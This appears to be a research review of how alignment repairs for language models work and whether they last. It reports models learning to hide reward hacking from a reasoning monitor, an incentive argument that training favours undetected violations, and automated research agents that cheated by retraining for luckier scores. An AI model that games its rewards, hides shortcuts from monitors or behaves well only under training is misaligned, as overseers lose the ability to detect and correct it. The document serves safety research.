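The cue for misaligned answers can be as ordinary as a mention of fishing. In one training set, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After training on this set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip.

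Models that had first learned from insecure code still misbehaved on prompts with coding cues after later training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Inoculation prompts could also trigger misbehavior, as could harmless prompts of a similar form. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, generally reduced this misbehavior but did not eliminate it.

The repairs often ended misbehavior under ordinary prompts and made it less common under cued ones. But a developer can't rely on standard tests alone to confirm that a repair worked. It also needs prompts that resemble the bad data, which it can write only if it knows what the bad data was. If the developer trains a successor on the old model's answers, few of the answers to ordinary questions will show the misbehavior, but answers to cued prompts, such as coding requests, could still pass it on.

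### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Penalizing a behavior can also hide it, as Google found by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, this was a small run and not part of any production model.

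During training, the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Hacking words fell much more steeply than that, so the model may also have become briefer or vaguer about the hacks it still mentioned. A developer who searched the reasoning for such words would have thought hacking was decreasing.

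In a comparable Google run where the grader no longer received the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the reasoning is therefore the most likely cause, although two runs can differ by chance.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the problem is more general. If breaking a safety rule earns an extra reward g, and a monitor that catches a fraction d of violations imposes a penalty L, breaking the rule pays whenever

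g > d × L

With a gain of g = 2 per violation and a penalty of L = 10 for each one caught, a monitor that catches 30% of violations makes them a net loss for the model, because the average penalty is 3. If the model learns to evade the monitor so that only 10% are caught, the average penalty falls to 1 and violations become a net gain again. More training can therefore make a model less safe. Baum adds that better monitors help but don't solve the problem, and that a model that can recognize alignment training may learn to obey the rules only during that training. The argument concerns incentives, so it can't show how often training produces such a model.

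### Automating the search for repairs

A repair can look better than it is, so developers need to check it on tests that weren't used to design it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner included this check in a large automated search, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and carried out through an Anthropic fellowship program. For each of ten problems, such as sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

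The agents tuned their methods on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved therefore scored zero overall. The agents never saw the examples in these benchmarks and didn't know there was also a held-out benchmark.

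For each problem, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in audits where another model invented new scenarios. These results are much better evidence than a gain on the tests that guided the search. Tuning on a single benchmark did not produce a repair that generalized.

But the repairs were only partial. In extra runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods still passed the researchers' check for lost abilities, because it would miss most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

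The search selects the methods that score best, and the agents sometimes tried to exploit this. A monitor and a later review identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method, but even without cheating, picking the best of roughly 150 noisy results makes the selected method look somewhat better than it is.

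Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is less convincing than those on held-out benchmarks because Sonnet 5 had tuned the examples using the same kind of audit that produced the score.

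These methods add a corrective step without identifying the step that caused the problem. A developer would have to reapply them to every new model, and later training could undo them. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Evidence that the next model stayed repaired

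None of these experiments followed a repair through a second full model generation, though tests of some kinds of repair came closer than others.

| What the developer repairs | Best evidence that the repair works | Evidence about later models |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Chen and colleagues' gains on held-out tests | None |
| The data | Goodfire's filtering; Blank and colleagues' reversed labels | Models retrained from the same starting point improved |
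| The scoring | Liu and colleagues' edited reward model | Two newly trained chatbots were less wordy |
| The release rule | OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | None about what training produces next |

A repair to one model is the least likely to last, because a successor trained from new weights doesn't inherit it. In the earlier worked example, a cleaned model stayed nearly free of the habit for ten model generations while the biased grader slowly brought it back. In a real case, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this narrow repair didn't carry over to GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often even without that personality.

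Fixes to data or scoring have better support because researchers compared new models trained with the change to models trained without it. Each experiment covered only one round of training, so it can't show whether the behavior would return through old outputs, another grader or public text.

A developer with a better release rule can only reject trained models, unless they also use the rule to choose which training recipes to keep. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes that kind of selection mathematically. Such selection can make a useful feature of the recipes more common over time, but it can fail when the evaluation rewards something other than what the developer wants. For instance, a rule that promotes models that admit to few shortcuts would have favored the model in Google's accidental experiment.

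Among released models, Anthropic's sandbox results come closest to showing a lasting repair, since the low rate in Opus 5.5 continued in Mythos 5.2. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Neither result shows which step the companies changed, and a model that has learned to hide its shortcuts could also appear to cheat less.
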